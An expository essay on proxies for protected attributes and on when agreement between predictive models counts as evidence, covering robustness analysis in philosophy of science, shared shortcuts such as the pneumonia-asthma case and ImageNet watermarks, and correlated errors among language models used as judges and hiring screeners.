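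*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* gives this idea a legal history. In the 1920s the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was white and so eligible for citizenship. The question before the court mentioned his caste, ancestry and birthplace. The article argues that if officials have used such facts to determine people's race, it is paradoxical for a statistician to treat race as a separate variable and subtract its influence from those facts. American courts have been inconsistent about which variables count as proxies for race. They have recognised location and ancestry in some cases, but declined to recognise pending criminal charges or hairstyles that are strongly associated with race. The article concludes that no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy and that deciding which variables count is political.

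The constitutive view is a problem for causal graphs. An arrow from race to postcode requires the two to be distinct, because a thing does not cause its own parts. If living in a segregated area is part of what being Black consists in, the definition that Kilbertus and colleagues give needs an arrow that cannot be drawn. Hellman thinks the dispute matters less in practice, because if the law treats proxies as it treats the attribute itself, there is no need to decide whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or a part of it. That works only for traits that qualify under both descriptions, and Hellman acknowledges that some constitutive traits may not count as proxies.

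### Why deleting proxies leads a learner to find others

Known proxies are hard to delete because criteria that are "genuinely relevant" to a decision may also reveal who belongs to a protected group, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains, quoting Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Deleting all such criteria could leave little to predict with, and removing only the obvious ones may not help much, because a learning algorithm searches for any combination of inputs that reduces its errors. If race carries information about default that the remaining variables do not capture more directly, a combination that recreates race will also reduce those errors.

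Features that each weakly predict a person's group can together predict it accurately. Suppose that each of 25 features matches a person's group 65% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority of the 25 then identifies the group correctly for about 94% of people, and deleting any four features lowers this only to 92%. None of the 25 would be on anyone's red list, because each value of a feature is less than twice as common in one group as in the other, far short of the 19 times in the example of Sharma's test. Real features overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly as features are added, but modern lenders may also have hundreds of them.

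Prince and Schwarcz expect reliance on proxies to be strongest when the forbidden attribute is "directly predictive", meaning that the available data contain no more direct measure of whatever makes it useful. Genes are directly predictive for a life insurer. Race in the lending example is not, because it is related to default only through debt. Reconstructing ethnic group improves a model's predictions only if the model lacks accurate records of debt. Collecting better data can therefore reduce reliance on proxies, and deleting an informative variable can increase it.

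Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead of keeping it unchanged or deleting it. The length of someone's credit history helps predict repayment, but a very long history reveals that the person is old. Capping the recorded length would hide the oldest applicants among the others and preserve the rest of the information. Sharma's method learns such adjustments automatically, using data on group membership only during training. But it works on one feature at a time, so it would leave the 25 weak clues unchanged.

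## When agreement between models is evidence

Suppose that a lender trains three models to predict default, and all three predict that a certain applicant will default. The lender would probably be more confident than if only one of them had. The reasoning behind this confidence has four steps:

1. Several models give the same result.
2. The models differ in their assumptions.
3. Models that differ in this way would be unlikely to give the same result if it were false.
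4. Therefore the result is probably true.

Philosophers of science call a result robust if it holds across different models, and they call the practice of varying models to see which results survive robustness analysis. (In machine learning, "robust" more often describes a model that keeps its performance when conditions change.)

The third step is the hardest to establish. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) gives a case where it clearly holds. Several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and suppliers all show that a person weighs 300 pounds. Any one scale might be faulty, but there is no reason to think they share a fault, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong in the same way. Harris doubts that this reasoning carries over to models. A person's weight causes the scales' readings, which explains why they match, but the truth of a result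 does not cause a model to produce it.

### How much three agreeing models add

Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. All three answer yes.

If the three models' errors are independent, then for a given correct answer, one model's mistake does not make the others' mistakes any more or less likely. The chance that all three answer yes is then 0.8³ = 0.512 if yes is correct and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is not. When all three answer yes, the probability that yes is correct is therefore 0.512 / 0.520, or 98.5%. If the models are copies of one another, the second and third answers add no information, and the probability is 80%.

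Now suppose that half the time all three models follow a common cue, which is right 80% of the time, and that the other half they err independently. Each model is still right 80% of the time. The chance that all three answer yes is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656 if yes is correct, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104 if it is not. When all three answer yes, the probability that yes is correct is then 0.656 / 0.760, or about 86%. A cue that operates only half the time therefore removes about two thirds of the increase in probability that the second and third models would have provided if their errors were always independent.

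Adding more models of the same kind does not solve the problem:

| Models, all answering yes | Independent errors | Copies | Common cue half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 80% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 80% | 86.3% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% | 84.9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 80% | 81.9% |

In the last column, agreement among ten models is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Ten models that err independently are unanimous only about 11% of the time, so when all ten agree, there is about a 90% chance that they are following the cue. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, accept that a large number of modelling frameworks is less likely to share a hidden assumption. But they add that numbers alone provide no strength, because whether the frameworks share such an assumption is an empirical question.

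Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* reports a simpler formula from the philosopher William Wimsatt. If each of n methods independently misleads with probability p, the chance that all of them mislead is pⁿ. For the three models, this chance is 0.8% before anyone has seen the answers. Once all three have answered yes, the chance that they are wrong is 1.5%, because three independent models all agree in only 52% of cases.

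The fourth step also depends on how likely the result was to begin with. If only 5% of applicants default, three predictions of default raise the probability to 77% if the errors are independent, 25% with the common cue and 17% if the models are copies. In the last two cases the predictions are evidence of default, but the applicant will still probably repay. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, distinguishes incremental confirmation, which raises a probability, from absolute confirmation, which makes it high, and claims only that robustness provides the first. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that incremental confirmation does not require independence, but that high confidence requires showing that every false assumption in the models is independent.

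### Levins's robust theorems

The best-known form of the argument from agreement between models comes from the ecologist Richard Levins. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he observed that every mathematical model of a population contains artificial assumptions, so it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, we have a robust theorem, and "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* traces the phrase to old advice for left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, and notes that Levins did not offer the method as a guarantee of truth.

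One of Levins's robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can cope with a wide range of conditions. His first model has two kinds of habitat and compares how well each type of organism does in both. The second has a continuous range of environments and a fixed total of fitness for a population to spread across them. Both models are used to find the best possible population, and both ignore how organisms inherit their traits. Levins therefore added a third model, with one gene in two variants, which led to a similar result. The third model was useful because it removed an assumption the first two shared.

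Levins also described two models that agreed because of a shared flaw. Both implied that a high intrinsic growth rate, r, leads to a smaller average population. One was the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is population size and K is the number that the environment can support. The other was quite different, with many species of predators and prey and no K. But in both models a high r makes a population crash faster as well as grow faster. Biologists had not intended r to mean this, and it may not be true. Adding a predation term, −px, to the logistic equation can reverse the result, because the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is larger. Counting the models would not have revealed the flaw, which Levins found by examining what r did in each of them.

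### Whether agreement can replace observation

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that if we know at least one of the models is true, then a result they all imply is true. If we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement does not establish the result. Before answering this objection, Weisberg (2005) points out in *Robustness Analysis* that modellers turn to robustness analysis when all their models are idealised, and therefore false, which is one of the situations where Orzack and Sober say it fails. Orzack and Sober also suspected that agreement might reflect only "something common among the frameworks", as Houkes and colleagues quote them.

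*A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins 1993) argues that models are usually partly true and partly false. The models share a core, C, and differ in other parts, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C and V₁ together imply a result R, and so do C and V₂, then C implies R whenever V₁ or V₂ holds. If the Vs cover every possibility, C alone implies R. Even if they don't, covering a wider range of possibilities gives more confidence that R depends on C.

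This reply defends a more modest conclusion than the fourth step, that the result probably follows from what the models share. Observation still has to show that the shared part is true. The shared part also makes it implausible that the models' results are strictly independent, even given that R is true. As Harris points out, if we already know that R is true of some real population, learning that one model with core C implies R should still make us expect the same of another model with that core.

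Weisberg concedes more in his answer to Orzack and Sober. He uses the Volterra principle, that a pesticide that kills both predators and prey will increase the number of prey relative to predators. In the simplest model, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the death rate of the predators. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. Putting a limit K on the prey population changes much of the model's behaviour, but the pesticide still lowers the ratio, which becomes r(abK − m)/(aKm), where a is the rate of capture. The pesticide also lowers the ratio in a model that limits how much each predator can eat.

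Weisberg concludes that robustness analysis identifies principles like this one but does not confirm them. Our confidence that they apply to real animals comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, the evidence that equations of this kind can represent populations at all.

More recently, as Lehtinen reports, McLoone, Orzack and Sober have argued that accounts of confirmation by robustness depend on learning tautologies. Whether assumptions imply a result is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know it. Lehtinen replies that modellers are not perfect reasoners and can rationally change their beliefs when they learn what their assumptions imply.

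Learned predictive models avoid part of this dispute because their accuracy on held-out data, such as 80%, is observed and does not depend on anyone's confidence in the equations. But developers also have to measure how often the models are wrong on the same cases.

### Agreement that rules out a rival explanation

Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong requirement even for experiments. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water, and later observers saw the same motion with other particles and in other liquids. An experiment with dust in water and one with dust in ethanol share most of their apparatus, so a fault in one would make a fault in the other more likely. Yet the physicist Jean Perrin reasonably treated the whole series as evidence that invisible movements in the liquid were pushing the particles.

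On Schupbach's account, a new method of detection confirms a hypothesis when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. For example, one rival explanation of Brownian motion was that something alive in the pollen caused it. Brown ruled this out when he saw the same motion in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) sets out the formal conditions. The hypothesis and the rival must both explain the results so far, and they must compete as explanations. The hypothesis must lead us to expect that the next method will give the same result, the rival must lead us to expect that it won't, and the method must then give the same result.

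When the three models with a common cue all answered yes, the probability that yes was correct was 86.3%. A fourth yes can lower or raise that probability, depending on which model gives it. If the fourth model follows the same cue whenever the others do, the probability drops slightly, to 85.7%. If it is as accurate as the others but cannot detect the cue, and errs independently of them, the probability rises to 96%.

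Lehtinen objects that Schupbach's formal treatment assumes the new model is almost certain to agree if the hypothesis is true, which is plausible only when the new model barely differs from the old ones. The calculation doesn't depend on this assumption. The fourth model would output yes 80% of the time if yes were correct, and its agreement is still strong evidence because it would output yes only 20% of the time otherwise.

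### Models compared with instruments and witnesses

Lehtinen lists Dethier among several philosophers who hold that agreement between models can confirm a result. One ground for this view is that the probability calculus does not distinguish models from instruments. A radar gun can provide evidence that a stone dropped a second ago is falling at about 10 metres per second, and so can a calculation from a model of gravity. For any two reports E₁ and E₂, whatever their source, the odds on a hypothesis H are multiplied by

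[P(E₁|H) / P(E₁|¬H)] × [P(E₂|H) / P(E₂|¬H)] × [S(H) / S(¬H)],

where ¬H means that H is false and S(H) = P(E₁, E₂|H) / [P(E₁|H) P(E₂|H)]. S is 1 for independent reports and greater than 1 for reports that occur together more often than independent ones would. For two of the models with the common cue, each of the first two factors is 4, S is 1.125 if yes is correct, and S is 3 if it is not. The odds are therefore 4 × 4 × 0.375 = 6 to 1, which gives the 85.7% in the table.

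If two models are never wrong together, S(¬H) is zero and their agreement is conclusive, so independence is not the best case. The formula also contains no term for whether the models' assumptions are compatible. A model with false assumptions can still give accurate answers, as Newtonian models of the solar system do. Rival models of the same thing can therefore both be reliable on the same question, even if, as some philosophers object, they contradict each other and at most one can be correct.

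Harris's later paper argues that Schupbach's account, at least, does not extend to most such cases. The movement of molecules explains why each of Brown's samples moved, but a fact about the climate explains a simulation's output only if we also suppose that the simulation is adequate for the question, and not by luck. Harris considers two climate simulations that treat clouds in incompatible ways and both put equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, above 2 °C. If the treatment of clouds matters to the result, at most one simulation can be adequate other than by luck, so the hypothesis that both are adequate in this way is false. If it doesn't matter, the simulations were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicts that they would differ. Harris adds that modellers who don't know whether the treatment of clouds matters are no better off,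 since they must be in one of these two situations.

The argument about modellers in doubt is the least convincing part. They can assign some probability to the claim that clouds don't matter and both simulations are adequate, and some to the claim that the result depends on how the first simulation treats clouds. They should expect the simulations to agree if the first claim is true, but not if the second is. Agreement therefore seems to meet Schupbach's requirement, although both simulations could still share some other error.

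Harris accepts that agreement between models can be evidence. Imagine a room in which exactly one person witnessed a murder and the others can only guess. Everyone an investigator questions names the same suspect. The more people agree, the more likely it is that the witness is among them. Suppose there are five people and ten equally likely suspects, the witness is truthful, and the others guess independently at random. The probability that the named suspect is guilty is 28% after one answer, then 46%, 64%, 82% and finally 100%. In a second room, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer, so questioning a second person adds no information.

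Learned models could resemble the people in either room. The calculation for the first room also assumed that a witness was present, but a lender has no assurance that any of the models has captured what makes a particular applicant default. Harris says the strength of the parallel argument for models depends on how well they sample the range of possible adequate models.

### A correct prediction and the right variables

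A lender might also want to conclude from agreement that the models rely on the right variables, such as causes of default rather than stand-ins for them. Agreement is much weaker evidence for this. In the earlier paper, Harris discusses a proof by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that agreement between instruments confirms a hypothesis under certain conditions. One condition is that unreliable instruments give answers at random. Bovens and Hartmann warn that their proof does not cover instruments that accurately measure the wrong feature, because those instruments will also agree with one another. For example, several good scales will show the same weight for a person in a heavy coat, and all of them will overstate the person's weight.

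Models that rely on postcode are instruments of this kind. In the lending example, three models that predict default for everyone in a flagged postcode would agree on all 1,000 applicants, and so would three models that predict default for everyone with high debt. Agreement is equally likely whether the models use postcode or debt, so it is not evidence about which one they use.

Agreement is slightly more informative when we know what one of the models relies on. Suppose the lender knows that model A uses debt, and thinks it equally likely that a new model uses debt or postcode. The new model is certain to agree with A about a randomly chosen applicant if it uses debt, and has a 95% chance of agreeing if it uses postcode. One agreement therefore raises the probability that it uses debt from 50% to 51.3%. If the lender already knows that the applicant is among the 950 whose debt and postcode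 match, agreement doesn't change the probability. If the applicant is known to be among the other 50, a single agreement shows that the new model uses debt.

The second conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that models relying on the wrong variables would have given different answers *in the cases tested*. This premise is least plausible for the best proxies, which match the cause in almost every available case. Weisberg claims, more optimistically, that if a sufficiently varied set of scientific models shares a structure, the real phenomenon very likely has a corresponding causal structure. Harris objects that inferring what holds in the world from what holds in all the models needs its own justification. Learned models call for particular caution because every kind of model trained on records from the first region can exploit the link between postcode and debt there.

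Models can also use the right variables and agree on a wrong prediction. Every model that relied only on debt would predict default for the 40 applicants in the first region who have high debt but repay.

### Which differences between learned models matter

Model A predicts default from debt and model B predicts it from postcode, so they share no inputs. Of the people A predicts will default, 80% do, and the figure is the same among those B also predicts will default. B's agreement is no further evidence of default, because once a person's debt is known, their postcode gives no more information about whether they will default.

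B's agreement becomes useful if, as in the earlier variant of the example, the application forms record debt wrongly for 100 people and the mistakes are unrelated to postcode. A's predictions of default are now right only 61% of the time overall, but 79% of the time when B agrees, because the recording mistakes that affect A's predictions do not affect B's. A difference between models is therefore relevant when it makes them err on different cases.

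Houkes and colleagues distinguish three ways of varying a scientific model: changing its numerical settings, changing its assumptions, and changing the whole framework, for example from equations about populations to a simulation of individual animals. Intuitively, models with different frameworks seem the most independent. For learned models, the closest parallel is a change of architecture, such as replacing decision trees with a neural network. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its value. Harris notes that two broadly similar climate models that treat clouds differently may cover more of the relevant uncertainty than two models with very different structures.

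By Schupbach's test, each kind of difference between learned models counts against a particular rival explanation of their agreement and leaves others standing:

| What differs | Explanation that agreement counts against | Errors the models can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers used to start training | An accident of one training run | Those due to architecture, data or labels |
| Architecture | One architecture's way of generalising | Those due to data or labels |
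| Sample of cases from the same source | An accident of which cases were sampled | Associations peculiar to the source; wrong labels |
| Source of the cases | An association found only in the first source | Labels that are wrong in the same way everywhere |
| Outcome used as the label | A peculiarity of one way of recording the outcome | Mistakes in the record of the case itself |

Shared labels are easy to overlook because they stay the same when the architecture changes. Suppose several models predict reconviction as a target proxy for reoffending, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. People in the closely watched neighbourhoods will be reconvicted more often for the same conduct. Decision trees and neural networks can both learn this pattern. Their agreement is then evidence that a person will be reconvicted, but not that the person is more likely to reoffend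 than someone elsewhere. A model trained on another measure of reoffending, such as confidential surveys, might disagree with them.

The last row of the table applies even to models that different companies trained on different data. If the models all use the same application form, they are more like several people reading one scale than several separate scales, because a mistake on the form can cause errors in all their predictions.

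A model with separate sources of error can be the better one to consult even if it is less accurate than the others, perhaps because its developers had fewer records or a noisier label. In the example with the common cue, a fourth model that was right only 60% of the time, but erred independently of the others, would raise the probability of yes from 86% to 90% if it also predicted yes.

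## Models that agree because they share a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is about. Models that learn from the same data can all learn the same shortcut, and their agreement then does not reveal it. The shared shortcut sometimes comes from the data, the label, a training method, or the way doctors treated the patients in the records.

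### Pneumonia, asthma and intensive care

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models that predicted which patients would die, including a logistic regression, a neural network, a set of if-then rules and a method that looks up the most similar earlier patients. All eight learned from the records of 9,847 hospital patients, and the researchers tested them on another 4,352. Each model picked out the patients who seemed most likely to survive, and its error rate was the share of those patients who had died. Whether the models picked out 10% of the patients or 60%, their error rates were within one percentage point of one another.

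Methods as different as these eight can agree that a patient is at low risk because they all learned a pattern that depends on how patients were treated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule, found by the project's rule-learning program, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A doctor who relied on the low predicted risk and sent such a patient home would have denied the patient the care that made the risk low.

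The logistic regression had learned the same thing, since it gave asthma a negative weight. Nobody could read the neural networks this way, but the researchers reasoned that they must have learned the pattern too, and decided against using them on patients. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the same records. It adds up a separate risk curve for each variable, plus a few for pairs of variables. This model also scored asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers therefore saw the asthma pattern directly in three kinds of model, but only inferred it in the neural networks.

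The models' shared shortcut came from a treatment policy. Testing on held-out patients could not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who developed the rule-based model, warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that the database contained only people admitted to hospital, so a model could learn only who was likely to die there. Cooper and colleagues stated that the project had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma. A trial that sent patients home at random would have tested it directly, but Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical.

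The link between asthma and survival was causal under the usual treatment policy, because asthma led doctors to order intensive care, which lowered the risk of death. The models estimated P(death | asthma) under that policy, but the doctors needed P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). The models' agreement on the first probability could not establish the second.

### Health-care costs in place of illness

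Models can also share a flaw because their developers chose the same label. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, as shown by signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted health-care costs as a target proxy for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them at the same level of illness, and their scores were too low. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

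This evidence comes from a single algorithm, so it does not measure agreement between models. But the paper describes the algorithm as typical of an approach used across the industry and affecting millions of patients. If a health system had checked the algorithm against a second one that also predicted cost, the two would probably have agreed, just as models that predict reconviction can agree without showing who reoffends. More accurate algorithms would have made the check more misleading, because two accurate predictions of cost must be similar no matter how poorly cost reflects illness.

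### A watermark on photographs of cartons

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used to train and compare image models. One category is "carton" (a cardboard box). *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that many of the carton photographs used for training have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has one. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, recognised 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

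To find out which models relied on the watermark, Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every validation image and retested a range of models. It repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", so its wording differed from that of the watermarks in the training images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | Main training images | All images | Carton images |
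|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| Smaller vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet | −8.7 | +34 |
| Larger vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | LAION, 2 billion images | −3.6 | +16 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned on ImageNet (ViT-H/14) | 3.6 billion images | −3.1 | +18 |

Every model tested lost accuracy overall, by 10.7 points on average, but became better at recognising cartons. The watermark covers part of the picture, which probably explains much of the overall loss. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, while the average probability it gave to "carton" across all images rose by less than 8 points. The improvement on cartons is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because covering part of a carton should not make it easier to recognise unless the model uses the watermark as a clue. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the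 validation set has only 50 images per category, so a 16-point gain represents eight photographs.

The result for CLIP matters most for judging agreement, because Li and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and it had learned from LAION, a far larger collection that also contains photographs of cartons with watermarks. Li and colleagues suspect that the association between cartons and watermarks comes from the web, where carton factories mark their product photographs. Two collections compiled by different people can therefore contain the same shortcut, and a model trained on one is not an independent check on a model trained on the other.

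Training ResNet-50 to rely less on texture did not reduce its reliance on the watermark. A version trained on images with altered textures gained 52 points on cartons when the watermark appeared, compared with 40 for the ordinary version.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

In these three cases, people identified the shortcut and then reasoned about which models shared it. Often nobody knows what the shortcut is, and the only clue is that models agree more often than expected. But two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common, because both are usually right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

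One way to allow for this is a measure called error consistency, which Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, use to compare image models. It adapts a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Here o is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected if they erred independently. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' accuracies, then e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The models' errors overlap no more than chance would produce when κ is 0, and they fall on exactly the same cases when κ is 1.

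In the first region of the lending example, models A and B agree on 95% of applicants, although one relies on debt and the other on postcode. Chance would produce about 82% agreement, so κ is 0.72. In the second region, where debt and postcode are independent, κ falls to 0.08. A high κ therefore shows that something is making two models err together, but not that they rely on the same variable.

When a question has several wrong answers, researchers can apply a stricter test by measuring how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. The test is useless for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, because two wrong models always give the same answer.

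### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this test to the kind of models that power chatbots. They used two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The chance figure is lower there because most of the questions had ten options.

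Some of the overlap comes from models sharing an architecture or a developer. Two Meta models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. One of them adds image recognition to a language model closely related to the other. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing an architecture raised the rate by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6, after allowing for other features of the models. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

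More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate is about 74%. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and others, using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

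These figures show that the errors overlap, but not why. Shared training text is a plausible cause, since developers draw on much of the same material, but Kim and colleagues did not test it. The features they did record, such as developer and accuracy, account for 34% to 61% of the variation between pairs of models.

The comparison with random guessing may also make the overlap look more suspicious than it is, because some wrong answers attract more errors than others. If one of the three wrong answers attracted three quarters of all errors and the other two split the rest, two models with independent errors would choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both erred, almost exactly the figure for Helm. The overlap would then come from how the questions were written. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct and may attract better models. Mistakes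 in the answer key could have a similar effect, because good models would all choose the correct answer and be marked wrong. Such cases would make up a larger share of the recorded errors of better models.

Overlapping errors make one model an unreliable judge of another, whatever causes the overlap. Suppose a judge that is right on 80% of questions grades a model that is right on 70%, and accepts any answer that matches its own. Both are right on 65% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If their wrong answers matched on a third of the questions both got wrong, the judge would accept 65% + 5% = 70% of the model's answers, which equals its true score. If they matched on 60% of those questions, the judge would accept 65% + 9% = 74%. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation when they used leading models' answers as the answer key. The judges generally overrated models less accurate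 than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Models might agree beyond chance simply because some cases are easy and others are nearly impossible. The calculation behind κ treats all cases as equally difficult. If every model gets the easy half of the cases right and the hard half wrong, κ will be 1 even though no model has influenced another and none uses a shortcut.

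Meding and colleagues found something close to this on ImageNet. They trained 13 versions of one image network, varying the architecture, the order of the data, the random starting point and several other features. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the validation images and all were wrong on 14.3%. If the errors had been independent and the images equally difficult, 13 models that were each right about 69% of the time would all have been right on less than 1% of the images. The κ between versions was about 0.7 whichever feature the researchers changed. Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than allowing small random variations in the computer's arithmetic.

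They then tested 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP and a network that sees an image only as a set of small patches. All the models, or all but one, were right on 46.0% of the images, which the paper calls trivial, and wrong on 11.5%, which it calls impossible. Mislabelled images accounted for only a small part of the impossible group. When the researchers removed both groups, κ fell sharply and was close to zero for many pairs of models. Meding and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of the images had been hiding real differences between the models.

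That conclusion is only partly justified, because the removal itself lowers κ. Between two and nine of the 11 models were correct on each image left in the second comparison. If the images were spread evenly over that range and the models were equally accurate on them, the average pair would agree on 55% of the images and have a κ of 0.09. This would be true whatever had made the models agree on the removed images. Meding and colleagues are right that a particular pair could still agree closely on the remaining images, but the average over all pairs cannot be very high.

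An experiment with people provides better support for the role of difficulty. People without training in machine learning were shown one trivial and one impossible image, and they identified the one that was easier for the networks 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Something visible in the images makes many of them hard, and it need not be a quirk that the networks share.

The same problem appears in the pneumonia study, where Cooper and colleagues counted the errors that five of their models shared. When each model predicted that about 60% of the test patients would survive, it wrongly included roughly 75 of the 451 who died. If the models' errors had been independent among the patients who died, the expected number missed by all five would be 0.06, but all five missed 33. A majority vote would have missed 64, compared with about 16 if the errors had been independent. Some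 patients look fairly well on arrival and die anyway, and any sensible model would miss them, so these counts can't be used to tell how much the models' treatment of asthma contributed.

An image can also be difficult because it lacks the shortcut that the models rely on. For example, a carton is harder to classify in a photograph without a watermark if the model relies on watermarks to recognize cartons. If every model in a comparison relies on the watermark, the photograph will appear to be difficult for all of them. To tell whether difficulty explains the agreement, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the models, or an experiment that changes only the suspected shortcut.

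### Ten language models choosing job applicants

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran such an experiment on hiring. They tested ten openly available language models from ten developers, including Google, IBM and Alibaba. Each model had a base version, trained mainly to continue text, and a post-trained version, trained further to be more useful, for example by imitating good answers. Comparing the two versions shows how post-training affects agreement.

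Each prompt described a job vacancy and two applicants and asked which one to interview. Bone and colleagues built the vacancies and applicants from statistics on real job advertisements and online career profiles in 76 occupations, with ten pairs of applicants for each. They then made eight copies of every pair, changing only the name and graduation year of one applicant to suggest a different combination of race (Black or white), sex and age (under 35 or over 45). Each model was given each copy 20 times, with the order of the applicants reversed in half of the trials, for a total of 121,600 prompts for each version of each model. The altered applicant's callback rate is the share of trials in which the model chose that applicant.

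This design let Bone and colleagues split the agreement between models into two parts. To measure shared demographic bias, they subtracted the callback rate for the applicant presented as a young white man from the rate for each copy of the same applicant, then calculated how closely these differences matched between models. To measure the rest, they averaged the callback rate over all eight copies, which cancels the effect of changing the name and year, and compared the averages between models. Post-training raised the average correlation between pairs of models by 0.092 for demographic bias and by 0.377 for the rest.

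Most of the extra agreement was therefore unrelated to the race, sex or age that the researchers had varied. Bone and colleagues think it probably arose because the post-trained models were better at choosing suitable applicants. As evidence, they measured how closely each applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. These measures explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for the base models and 16.5% for the post-trained ones. Demographic traits explained about 1.5% for both.

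This partly supports the view that models agree because some applicants are good, but it cannot settle the matter, because the split only separates demographic bias from everything else, which can include shortcuts. The measures of suitability compare the wording of a profile with the wording of a vacancy, and since the applicants were invented, nobody could check whether the ones who matched best would have done the job best. If ten models all favoured applicants whose profiles repeated words from the advertisement, they would appear to be good judges of talent whether or not they were. Some of the increase may also have arisen because the choices of a few base models hardly depended on the match at all. Two models that choose more or less at random cannot agree much, so training them to respond consistently to anything in the profiles could raise the correlation.

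### Who is turned down by nearly every model

Agreement matters to applicants because it determines whether someone rejected by one model has a chance with another. Bone and colleagues count an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models have a callback rate below 50% for that applicant. If each model independently had an even chance of preferring either applicant, about 1% of applicants would be systemically excluded. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

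| Result | Base versions | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, all applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Excluded, least affected demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
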